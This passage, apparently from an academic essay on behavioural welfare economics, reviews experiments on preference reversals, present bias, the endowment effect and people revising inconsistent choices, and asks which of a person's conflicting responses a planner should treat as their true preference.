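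Kahneman later told the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler), that he had left happiness research partly because people don't seem to want to maximise experience. "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives," he said. If so, a planner who maximises pleasant moments is serving a goal that many people don't have. But wanting satisfaction doesn't justify choosing the longer trial, since an extra half-minute in cold water does little for anyone's satisfaction with their life.

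### What a fully informed person would want

Other philosophers keep preferences as the standard but ask what the person would prefer if she knew more. On a simple informed-preference account, the P-bet is better for Ruth if a version of her who knew everything relevant would prefer it. On a more careful account, it is better for her if that informed version would want it for the real Ruth. Someone who knows a city perfectly has no use for a guidebook, but she could see that an ordinary visitor needs one.

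This works well for the light-bulb buyers who didn't know what their bulbs cost to run. It is harder to say what full information means when the options are experiences. The cold-water students knew both trials first-hand, and most chose the one with more pain. People who had only descriptions usually avoided it. If a person compares experiences badly, knowing them first-hand can lead to a worse choice than having only descriptions, even though first-hand knowledge is normally considered better. An informed-preference account therefore has to specify how the informed person remembers and compares experiences, as well as what she knows.

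In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised difficulties of this kind for accounts in which an informed person compares whole lives. Sobel doubted that one person could know every life from the inside. If she tries the lives one after another and remembers each, then after years as a touring musician she can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never known anything else. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, it is unclear how she could hold such different outlooks in mind together, or why anyone should trust her reaction when the memories returned.

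Rosati questions the informed person's authority. People's characters affect what they notice and how they respond to it, so someone able to appreciate every possible life might have to be very unlike the person she is meant to advise. Ruth could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should determine what is good for her.

Both objections are much weaker for small decisions. A person can learn how many calories are in a lunch without living several lives, and Ruth could learn what her bets are like by playing each a hundred times. But she might still pick the P-bet and put the higher price on the $-bet, because she could know both bets thoroughly without knowing how to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize. The planner could show her the conflict and invite her to reconsider, as some experimenters have done, but that would test the effect of reflection rather than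 of more information.

### Choosing today and choosing a month ahead

Some choices conflict because people make them at different times. Suppose Martin gives full weight to whatever happens today and multiplies the value of everything later by 0.7. He can have 100 units of enjoyment on one day or 120 on the next. (The units are enjoyment rather than money because he could receive money on one day and spend it on another.)

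| When Martin chooses | Value of the 100 | Value of the 120 | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the 100 | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | the 100 |
| A month ahead | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | the 120 |

Economists call this pattern present bias. In the usual model, a person on day k maximises u(c_k) + β[δu(c_{k+1}) + δ²u(c_{k+2}) + …], where c is consumption and u is the enjoyment it brings. The factor δ discounts each further day at a steady rate, while β reduces the weight of everything after today. Martin has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1.

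The long-run criterion sets β to 1, so the 120 is better no matter when he chooses, and taking the 100 leaves him 20 worse off. The main argument for this criterion is that a month ahead, neither option is immediately available, so he can compare them on equal terms. He would make the same choice two weeks or two days ahead, and he changes his mind only when the 100 is available at once. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's approach also supports this criterion. An episode's total utility does not depend on when someone assesses it, and discounting favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

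Bernheim reports further support for the long-run criterion from his work with Rangel, in which they don't assume that Martin ever makes a mistake. They treat the person at each moment as a separate self and look for lifetime plans that no other plan would improve on for every self. Because we can't learn from choices how a self feels about past consumption, a plan has to pass this test whatever those feelings are. In a standard setting, the plans that pass are the ones that are best from the standpoint of the first moment. If that moment is short, such a plan is close to the best plan by the long-run criterion, because the first self applies β equally to all later moments. But this result supports the criterion only for long plans. If Martin is choosing only between today and tomorrow, today is the first moment, and taking the 100 passes the test.

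### Other explanations of the same choices

Martin's choices also fit explanations that don't treat his impatience as a mistake. Bernheim lists six interpretations of the model, including the long-run criterion's view that the present has an irrational pull. One alternative is that Martin is irrationally anxious about the future. Suppose he truly discounts by 30% a day, so that 100 on any day is better than 120 on the next. His choice on the day is then correct, and worry about the future leads him to choose wrongly a month ahead.

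If Martin truly discounted by 30% a day, something 30 days away would be worth 0.7³⁰ of its value today, or about one part in 44,000. It is hard to believe that anyone cares so little about next month. This is a good reason to prefer the present-bias explanation, but it comes from a general view of what people care about, since both explanations predict the same choices.

Martin's choice could also come from bargaining between two parts of him. One values every day equally and has 70% of the bargaining power, and the other cares only about today. The 100 today then scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100, while the 120 tomorrow scores 0.7 × 120 = 84, as before. Models of online platform users similarly divide each user into an impulsive and a reflective self. Bernheim remarks that the same formula could describe a married couple who differ in patience. Few people would call the less patient spouse's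 wishes errors, so a planner needs some further reason to disregard the less patient part of Martin.

Resisting temptation might also be unpleasant in itself. If the effort of turning down the 100 on the day is as bad for Martin as losing 25, waiting is worth only 120 − 25 = 95 to him, and he is right to take the 100. A month ahead he has nothing to resist, so he is also right to choose the 120 then. On this explanation neither choice is a mistake, but he would be better off if the 100 were not available on the day.

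Bernheim doubts that brain scans could settle which explanation is right. If immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions, the scan still doesn't show which region's activity reflects the person's preference. One economist can call activity in the first region a bias towards the present, and another can call activity in the second a bias towards the future.

### Pension savings and hindsight

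The argument about the long run matters most for pensions, because present bias is the usual explanation for why people save little when young and regret it later. Oliver replies that the older self may have forgotten why the younger one spent the money, and that even the person may be unable to tell how much saving would have been best over their whole life.

His reply is persuasive about regret. Suppose a woman of 30 spends money on a trip worth 100 units of enjoyment to her, when saving it would have brought her 120 at 70. At 70 she gets only a memory worth 10 from the trip, and she wishes she had saved the money. But she would wish the same if saving had brought her only 20, even though the trip would then clearly have been the better use of the money. Her regret would be there either way, so it can't show that she saved too little. She also can't back up her regret with a choice, because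 nobody can give up a trip they have already taken.

Oliver's reply has less force against Martin's judgement a month ahead, because Martin made it when both options were still in the future and he had nothing to forget. The pension equivalent would be asking a woman of 20 how she wants to divide her money between age 30 and age 70. Neither would offer her immediate pleasure, but she would also know little about what she will want at those ages. Bernheim raises the same problem for measures of life satisfaction. If the planner is judging how well a 25-year-old's life is going, it is unclear whether to use her perspective at 25 or the one she will have at 50.

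The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people who expect their values to change should combine the values of their past, present and future selves. They give each self a weight, take the weighted average of how much each self values an option, and choose the option with the highest average. Suppose a woman of 30 is deciding whether to spend or save, and her selves value the options like this:

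| Self | Spend | Save |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 | 8 | 5 |
| At 30 | 10 | 6 |
| At 70 | 2 | 9 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, spending scores 7.2 and saving 6.7. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, spending scores 5.8 and saving 7.4. The proposal counts the younger self's preferences, which we would ignore if we went only by the pensioner's regret, and unlike majority voting it takes account of how strongly each self feels. But Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires everyone to use the same weights. He is also advising the person making the decision, and she can choose her own weights. A planner would have to choose them for her, and would need a common scale for comparing what she wants at 20 with what she will want at 70.

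### What paying to restrict oneself shows

People sometimes pay for commitment devices, which limit what they can do later. A saver may lock money in an account until a certain date, or a smoker may put down a deposit he loses if he fails a nicotine test. A month ahead, Martin values the 120 at 84 and the 100 at 70, so he would give up as much as 14 units of enjoyment that day to make sure he can't take the 100.

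Such a payment is better evidence than a pensioner's wish, because Martin gives something up. It shows that he expects to take the 100 if he can and now wants to prevent this. It also counts against the idea that he is only waiting to see how he feels on the day, since someone who thought his later judgement would be better would leave himself free to choose then.

His willingness to pay 14 for the restriction doesn't show that his earlier preference is the right one. He would pay the same 14 if irrational anxiety about the future explained his choices, and the payment would then be part of the mistake. If resisting temptation is unpleasant, he might pay to avoid the effort without being wrong about what to take. On the day, he might also pay to get out of the restriction.

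His willingness to pay isn't a reliable measure of what the device is worth to him either. By the long-run criterion the device gains him 20, but he would refuse it at a price of 16, because he multiplies the gain by 0.7 and counts today's cost in full. Someone else with the same bias might pay nothing, because he wrongly expects to wait for the 120 or wants to be free to act in an emergency. So low demand for such devices doesn't show that people are free of present bias.

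Offering Martin the device at least lets him decide in advance whether his earlier preference should prevail. Whoever runs it still has to decide whether to release him if he asks on the day.

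## Whether the cause of an inconsistency shows which response is wrong

Supporters of true preferences hope that explaining why someone's choices conflict will also show which choice to disregard. Bernheim accepts this only when the choices conflict because the person misunderstood the options, and Oliver thinks such cases are probably uncommon. Preference reversals are useful for comparing these positions because researchers have studied their cause for more than half a century and agree on much of it.

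### Reversals in the laboratory and the casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that a bet's probabilities mostly determined whether people chose it, while the amounts of money mostly determined what price people put on it. So they expected people to choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but to put a higher price on the second, and they set out to produce this reversal. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) reports three laboratory experiments that tested the prediction. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports a repeat of the test in a Las Vegas casino, where players bought chips with their own money and one lost more than $80.

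The last two columns of the table show how often participants who had picked one bet put the higher price on the other.

| Setting | People | Price they named | Stakes | Picked P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Picked $-bet, priced P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 173 | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Laboratory | 66 | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Laboratory | 14 | selling | real | 56% | 11% |
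| Casino | 44 | selling | real | 81% | 10% |

In the first experiment, participants also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they picked, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Those who picked the P-bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't, so by their own account, the reversals didn't come from choices between bets they liked almost equally.

Random slips can produce more reversals in one direction than the other, as the earlier example of a group who all preferred the P-bet showed. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips could explain their results. Suppose a share p of responses come from people who truly prefer the P-bet, and that slips in picking and in pricing are independent and equally common whichever bet someone prefers. Let a and d be the shares of consistent responses favouring the P-bet and the $-bet, and let b and c be the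 shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The left side can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The first experiment gives (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.544 − 0.456), or about 0.29. The other two experiments also give values above 0.25, so slips of this kind can't be the whole explanation. The test doesn't rule out pricing errors that favour the $-bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people make such errors because they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards far enough.

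The casino provided further support for this explanation. Half of the bets there lost money on average, and the theory implies that people price such bets by starting from the amount they could lose. The $-bet, with its large possible loss, should then get too low a price. Among the players who picked the $-bet from an unfavourable pair, 76% priced the P-bet higher, while only 20% reversed in the other direction. This counts against the idea that players exaggerated their prices to bargain or to keep playing, because that would have raised the price of the bad $-bets too. (Lichtenstein and Slovic left out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.)

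Later work on how people gather information fits this account. In the computer-based experiments reported in *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals*, Schkade and Johnson (1989) found that people spent less time choosing than pricing. When choosing, they often compared the options directly, and they distributed their attention differently than when pricing.

None of this shows that only the prices are wrong. Using 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the size of the possible losses affected people's picks but not their prices. People picked the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% when it had the smaller one. The ratio between the two prizes affected prices but had almost no relation to picks. Someone who cares about both winning and losing therefore seems to neglect the possible losses when pricing and the relative size of the prizes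 when picking.

Two participants described how they had priced the bets, and their accounts suggest different conclusions about their prices. One defended his price for a $-bet by saying it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. He then admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds. Bernheim's planner could discard his price as a characterization failure. The other said a bet's worth changed for him when he wasn't comparing it with anything. He hadn't misunderstood anything, so the planner would have to keep his price.

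Lichtenstein and Slovic changed their view of reversals between the two papers. In 1971, they declined to call reversals irrational, because rough methods of pricing save effort and may do little harm in a world that isn't designed to exploit them. In 1972, they wrote of a bias in pricing and of strategies "that do an injustice to his underlying system of values". The casino experiment strengthened their explanation of the reversals, but their new view also assumes that people have an underlying system of values which pricing distorts more than picking does, and neither experiment tested that assumption.

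### Paying people and putting them in a market

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott considered 13 possible explanations for reversals, several of which would have made them unimportant for economics. For example, the students might not have bothered to think about imaginary money, might have bargained out of habit, or might have distrusted the experimenters because they were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid some of their own students according to their answers and gave others a flat fee.

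Reversals persisted when students had money at stake. Students picked the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet in 69 of 273 pairs (25%) with incentives and 71 of 264 (27%) without them. Economists often cite different figures as evidence that incentives made reversals more common. Of the picks of the P-bet, 70% were followed by a higher price for the $-bet when money was at stake, compared with 56% when it wasn't. But students with money at stake also picked the P-bet less often, so these percentages are poor evidence that incentives increased reversals. The results are still good evidence that lack of motivation doesn't explain them.

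Markets have more effect on reversals. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people make repeated decisions in markets and on their own. After five rounds of one kind of auction, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and reversals were no longer more common in one direction. Choice tasks produced fewer reversals than pricing tasks, both in markets and in individual decisions.

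Experience may have taught the bidders what the bets were worth to them, which would mean their original prices were wrong. But the bidders may instead have been copying the market. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found signs that bids drifted towards the previous round's price. An experimenter could distinguish learning from copying by manipulating that price. If bidders end up near any price they are shown, the agreement between their bids and their picks is weak evidence of what they prefer.

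### What a cash option adds

Ruth's pick and prices could conflict because her choices run in a circle, or because she overprices the $-bet, underprices the P-bet, or does both. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these possibilities by adding a cash sum fixed in advance. They examined reversals where this sum fell between a person's two prices, as $4.50 would for Ruth, and checked whether the person chose the cash or the bet when offered each bet separately.

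Everyone in the table picked the P-bet over the $-bet but put the higher price on the $-bet.

| $-bet or cash | P-bet or cash | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | cash | choices run in a circle | 10.0% |
| cash | cash | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| cash | P-bet | both | 18.4% |

The second row shows how the diagnosis works. A person who prices the $-bet above $4.50 implies that she prefers the bet to $4.50. If she then takes the cash, her price was higher than her choice supports. Her price for the P-bet is consistent with her choice, because she priced it below $4.50 and took the cash there too. People overpriced the $-bet in 84% of the reversals, including those where they made both errors. Ruth belongs to the small group whose choices are circular, since in the earlier example she took the $-bet over $4.50 and $4.50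 over the P-bet.

Tversky and colleagues also tested whether people name strange prices because of how experimenters pay them. They used the prices only to rank the bets, and let participants play either the bet they had picked or the bet they had priced higher. Nobody could gain by exaggerating a price, but people still picked one bet and priced the other higher.

This diagnosis is impressive, but calling the $-bet overpriced assumes that direct choice is the standard. If the planner used prices as the standard instead, the same responses would show that people choose cash over the $-bet too readily.

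The best argument for using choice as the standard is that a selling price is meant to show what someone would choose. If Ruth says she wouldn't part with a bet for less than $5 and then takes $4.50 instead of it, the price she stated was wrong. Choices can also fail a consistency test that prices can't, because someone could choose A over B, B over C and C over A, while any three prices can be put in order. In 90% of the reversals, the choices formed a consistent order.

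However, a consistent order could come from a consistent bias. The people in the second row ranked the options from safest to riskiest, with cash first, the P-bet second and the $-bet last. An exaggerated fear of losing would produce the same ranking. To conclude that the prices are wrong, the planner has to assume that people don't give safety too much weight when they choose. Testing that assumption would require options whose value doesn't depend on how much someone ought to mind risk.

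Tversky and colleagues tested one such case, using delayed payments with no risk. Participants chose the smaller, earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the larger, later one 75% of the time. This supports their explanation that people give more weight to amounts of money when they answer in money, a tendency they call scale compatibility. The result leaves the standard just as uncertain, because Martin's case showed that people can disagree about how much delay ought to matter. Other experimenters later found similar rates of reversal with delayed payments but a different mix of causes. In their data, many choices were circular, and people priced both options higher than their choices implied.

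### What owners ask for a mug

The best-known evidence that owners ask for more than buyers offer is *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, 1990). The experimenters first had students trade tokens that each student could redeem for a stated sum. Trading went almost exactly as standard theory predicts, so the students seemed to understand the market. The experimenters then gave mugs to half of a group of 44. Because they handed the mugs out without regard to who liked them, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The median owner asked $5.25, and the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75.

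Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explain the gap by loss aversion: people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. This explanation could be true whether or not the owner's price is a mistake. If she would miss the mug, $5.25 may be right for her, while $2.25 is right for someone who never had one. If she would forget about the mug by the next morning, she has asked too much. A planner could ask former owners over the following weeks how much they missed their mugs, and whether they would buy them back at the price they received. But that would use experience or later choice as the standard, and loss aversion alone doesn't justify either.

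Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) suspected that the gap between buying and selling prices arose because participants didn't understand the procedure. People are used to selling high and buying low, so they may haggle even when it can only hurt them. With a procedure like the original one, Plott and Zeiler found a median selling price of $4.50 and a median buying price of $1.50. They then gave other participants detailed training, paid practice and anonymity. The gap disappeared, with medians of about $5 for sellers and $6 for buyers.

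Training raised the buyers' prices far more than it changed the sellers', which suggests that the buyers' original prices were the faulty response only if the training removed confusion and did nothing else. Participants had also earned money in the practice rounds, which might have made buyers willing to pay more. Andrea Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and again found no significant gap for mugs, but they found a persistent one for the lotteries used in the practice rounds. Plott and Zeiler replied that those rounds weren't a fair test because they were training. Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler (2015) then failed to reproduce the original result for mugs. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the gap in some experiments, but the claim that it explains all of it now looks doubtful.

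The gap also varies widely with what is being valued. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt (2014) combined 338 estimates from 76 studies and found that selling prices were on average about 3.3 times buying prices. The ratio was much lower for ordinary goods than for things people rarely trade, such as environmental improvements.

If each person had one true value and ownership added a fixed amount, a planner could estimate that amount and subtract it. People with high buying prices would also have high selling prices. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues (2017) tested this in a large, representative sample of American adults who valued a lottery ticket with real money at stake, and found a slightly negative correlation. Experiments with university students show a correlation of around 0.15 to 0.2. Knowing the average gap therefore hardly helps a planner work out what a particular person would pay from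 her selling price. These weak correlations may mean that both prices are very noisy, or that they measure different things. Asking the same people for each price several times would help to show which, since averaging reduces noise but leaves any real difference in place.

### Imagined and real payments

People usually say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the experimenter takes their money. James Murphy and three co-authors (2005) collected 28 studies and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real valuations was 1.35. The mean was 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps. For consumer goods, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of about 21%.

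If the question is what people will buy, it is reasonable to disregard the hypothetical answer, because it was a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Disregarding it is harder to justify when the question is welfare, because the planner has to assume that paying made people judge the good more accurately. Someone who said she would pay $20 for a water filter may refuse because she is short of cash this week, though she was right that it was worth $20 to her. Someone else may have said $20 because he didn't have to pay it when he answered.

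Follow-up questions can help tell these two people apart. In a field experiment on a diabetes programme, Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) counted a hypothetical "yes" only if the person was definitely sure. This brought the hypothetical answers into line with real purchases, which suggests that many of the extra "yes" answers came from people who hadn't made up their minds, rather than from people who firmly wanted the programme but were put off by having to pay. A planner could learn more by giving some participants extra cash before the real offer. If they then paid what they had said they would, the shortage of money would be the better explanation.

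### How long people take to choose

Even in a single setting, someone may pick one bet on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Economists often model this by assuming that the difference in value the person perceives between the bets varies around an average, and they take that average to be the person's preference. On this model, someone can choose one bet more often and still prefer the other. Suppose Ruth picks the P-bet on 60 of 100 occasions, when it seems better by 1 unit, and the $-bet on the other 40, when it seems better by 3. The average difference is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favour of the $-bet.

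Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that inferring preferences from choices like these requires an assumption about the noise. They show that response times can replace that assumption. People tend to decide faster when the difference between the options seems larger, so Ruth's 40 picks of the $-bet would be quick.

Let p be the share of occasions on which she chooses an option, and let F(t) be the fraction of those choices that she makes within t seconds. Ruth's data reveal that she prefers the P-bet if, for every t:

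p(P-bet) × F(t, P-bet) ≥ p($-bet) × F(t, $-bet)

and the left side is larger for some t. In other words, whenever we stop the clock, she must have picked the P-bet on at least as many occasions as the $-bet. Here is a case that passes:

| Time allowed | Picks of the P-bet | Picks of the $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 5 |
| 4 seconds | 40 | 20 |
| no limit | 60 | 40 |

If she had picked the P-bet 5 times and the $-bet 25 times in the first two seconds, the condition would fail and the planner could draw no conclusion from the majority.

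The condition works because each response time corresponds to a size of difference. Let d be the perceived difference in favour of the P-bet. If the condition holds, then for every size v, differences of at least v in favour of the P-bet are at least as common as differences of at least v against it. Adding up over all sizes gives the average difference:

E[d] = ∫₀^∞ [Pr(d ≥ v) − Pr(d ≤ −v)] dv ≥ 0

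Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that the standard models of noisy choice in both economics and psychology always produce data that meet the condition for one of the options. This solves a problem for anyone who has only one kind of choice to go on, but it assumes that the average of what Ruth perceives while choosing is what she prefers. If fear of losing pulls her towards the P-bet every time, that pull is part of the average and will show up in her response times. The method removes noise from her picks, but it doesn't show whether picking is a better guide to her preferences than pricing.

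In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016) used response times to study reversals. Their model assumes that people choose according to their true utilities, while their prices contain random error and tend to be too high for $-bets. It predicts that people take longer over choices that conflict with their prices. Suppose pricing adds 2 units to the $-bet. Someone who prefers the P-bet by 5 will still price the P-bet higher, but someone who prefers it by only 1 will price the $-bet higher. The people who reverse are therefore those with weaker preferences, who find the choice harder and take longer over it. Their experiment confirmed this prediction, but the result fits poorly with the ratings in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where people who reversed reported preferences as strong as those of people who did not.

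But these response times don't show that the prices are at fault. Suppose that the prices were right and that choosing added 2 units to the P-bet. Someone to whom the P-bet seemed 5 units better when she chose would really prefer it by 3, so she would also price it higher. Someone to whom it seemed 1 unit better would really prefer the $-bet by 1, so she would reverse. The slow choosers would again be the ones who reversed. The model puts the error in the prices by assumption, and a version that puts it in the choices makes the same prediction.

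A second experiment used ranking tasks instead of pricing. Reversals became much less common, which supports the idea that asking for an answer in money raises the value people put on the $-bet. It is weaker evidence that the choices are correct, because ranking bets is much like choosing between them, and the two tasks could share a bias. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to estimate bias as well as noise in surveys, but its method applies to the preferences of groups, and Ruth's planner needs to know Ruth's own.

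### How sure people are of their answers

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked participants who had just valued a lottery how likely it was that its true worth to them lay within a narrow range around their answer. Less certain participants' valuations varied less with the probability of winning. They valued small chances more highly than others did, and large chances less highly. Enke and Graeber explain this by supposing that people who can't work out a precise answer mix their best guess with an intermediate default.

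This could produce Ruth's prices even if she has no unusual taste for risk. Suppose she wants to price each bet at its average payoff, but treats every probability as if it were 30% closer to one half than it is.

- P-bet: 35/36 becomes about 83%, so she prices it at 0.83 × $4 − 0.17 × $1, or about $3.15.
- $-bet: 11/36 becomes about 36%, so she prices it at 0.36 × $16 − 0.64 × $1.50, or about $4.80.

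She would price the $-bet far above the P-bet even though their average payoffs differ by only about a cent. If she also reported being unsure of her prices and sure of her pick, a planner would have a reason to trust the pick more than the prices.

The strength of that reason depends on what she is unsure about. Enke and Graeber's question assumes that the lottery has a true worth to her, whether or not she has found it. On Bernheim's account of constructed preferences, she may be unsure because she has never settled how much a better chance matters compared with a bigger prize. Confidence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a person can be quite sure of an answer she reached by ignoring half of the information. The planner could give her a calculator and time to think. If her answers became more certain and settled on the same value from different starting points, she had probably been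 struggling with a calculation. If she became more certain but her answers still depended on the starting point, the planner would have less reason to think there had been a value to find.

### Bets with the risk taken out

Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for calculation errors where they can't be mistaken for preferences. In one kind of lottery, 10 of 100 boxes contain $25, the rest are empty, and the person receives the contents of one box chosen at random. The lottery's riskless copy pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. People commonly value such a lottery at more than $2.50 and undervalue lotteries with a high chance of winning, and economists usually attribute this pattern to people's attitudes to risk. Oprea found much the same pattern for the riskless copies, where the only reasonable answer is the average.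 People who made larger errors with the copies tended to show a stronger pattern with the lotteries.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea used a similar method to study choices about delayed payments. They asked people to value sums that were paid immediately but reduced in repeated steps, as discounting would reduce them. People showed much of the same apparent present bias even without a delay, so difficulty with the calculation is another possible explanation of choices like Martin's.

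Oprea's method gets closer than the others to an independent standard, because a copy is worth $2.50 whatever someone feels about risk. To conclude that people also misvalue real lotteries, we have to assume that their answers for the lotteries and the copies have the same cause. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) dispute that assumption in a comment on the paper. About three-quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and some may have thought that the copies were lotteries. Among those who made no errors, the usual pattern remained for the lotteries but largely disappeared for the copies.

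That is a serious criticism. If people who understand the copies value them correctly but still value lotteries above or below their average payoff, something about risk must matter to them. But people who pass every comprehension question are probably better at arithmetic, so leaving out the rest may remove the people who miscalculate. A better test would train everyone until they could explain what a copy pays, without telling them how to work out its value, and then see whether the pattern remained.

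Ruth's planner could try the method on her. The riskless copy of the P-bet is worth $3.86 and the copy of the $-bet is worth $3.85. If she understood the copies and priced the $-bet's copy at $3.85 but still priced the real $-bet at $5, difficulty with averaging wouldn't explain her price. If she instead priced the copies at $3.70 and $5, as she did the real bets, she would have undervalued the first by 16 cents and overvalued the second by $1.15. Correcting her prices for the real bets by the same amounts would give $3.86 and $3.85. The planner would then have good evidence that her prices were wrong, but the corrected prices would be so close that they would hardly support her pick.

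## Whether people correct their choices when shown the inconsistency

If a planner can't tell from the cause of a conflict which response is wrong, they could show Ruth both of her responses and ask whether she wants to change either. Bernheim and Rangel would say that her answer is just another choice in another context. But if nearly everyone who saw such a conflict dropped the same response and never went back to it, it would be hard to argue that the two responses deserve equal weight. Experimenters have run versions of this test since the 1960s, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

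### People who stand by their choices

Much of this work uses Allais's problem, in which people usually choose the certain $500,000 first and then the riskier gamble. Together, these choices break Savage's rule that lottery tickets paying the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice. Savage changed his own answer to obey the rule. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed each person an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the rule.

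In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for both sides before they chose. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call the results puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. People rated the argument against the rule as more compelling, yet most of them obeyed the rule in Allais's problem.

Later experimenters repeated the first test online with 147 people who could win real money. The 60 who broke the rule at the start read an argument for obeying it, and 32 of them switched to choices that did. The other 87 read an argument for Allais's pattern, and 33 of them switched to choices that broke the rule. In all, 65 of the 147 people switched, about as many into the inconsistency as out of it, so the number breaking the rule only went from 60 to 61.

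Oliver's claim that most people stood by their preference reversals is based on interviews by Lichtenstein. He cites a web page for an interview she conducted, but doesn't say how many people she interviewed or how many of them stood by their answers. This is weak support for a general claim about how people regard their reversals. He adds that her respondents appeared to understand the bets, which matters because someone who is still confused after an explanation has no reason to revise their answers.

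Oliver also concedes in a footnote, citing a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, that reversals have become less common in some circumstances, such as after financial feedback. This shows that people will give up a reversal when it costs them money, but not that they thought it was mistaken. If a dealer kept using Ruth as a money pump, she would have a good reason to change one of her answers even if she had meant all of them.

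### People who endorse a rule and then obey it

The earliest evidence on the other side comes from Kenneth MacCrimmon, who in 1968 had business executives make choices and read arguments for and against five rules of rational choice. He then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices obeyed the rules from the start or after the discussion. But half an hour with an expert puts some pressure on people, and later experimenters worried that the discussion had revealed which answers the expert favoured. When Herbert Moskowitz instead had people read one argument on each side, their choices in Allais's problem moved only slightly towards the rule.

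Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reduced this pressure by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any particular bets. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six rules drawn with coloured circles, where each circle could stand for any bet with prizes of up to $30. The transitivity rule, for example, said that if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C on the participant's behalf. Participants could accept the rule or make that last choice themselves, and their decision could affect their earnings. The experimenters also included the opposite of each rule, such as one under which they would choose C over A. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule and about 10% accepted its opposite.

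The participants then chose among bets that had produced violations in earlier experiments. In one example, someone takes a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 is also available, but prefers the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 bet isn't available. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their bets and a rule on one screen and could change their bets, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

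The table shows what participants did. The percentages are shares of conflicts, not people, so someone with many conflicts counts many times. A few conflicts ended in other ways.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed bets to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way from the same pair every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your choice when an option you rejected disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
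| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep your choice when a part shared by both bets changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your choice when both bets are mixed with the same third bet | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the bet with the better chance of a high prize, wherever "high" begins | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

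When participants resolved a conflict between their bets and one of the real rules, they usually changed the bets and kept the rule. When the rule was the opposite of a real one, they more often dropped it. This is fairly good evidence that many people want their choices to be consistent and were not just agreeing to whatever the experimenters showed them.

The fourth rule in the table is the one people break in Allais's problem, where the shared part is what tickets 12 to 100 pay. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants changed their bets to fit this rule in 12 of 22 conflicts. In the online repetition of Slovic and Tversky's test, 32 of the 60 people who had broken the rule switched to obeying it. The rates are almost the same, though 22 conflicts is a small number. The two experiments led to opposite conclusions largely because only the online one also gave people who had obeyed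 the rule an argument for breaking it.

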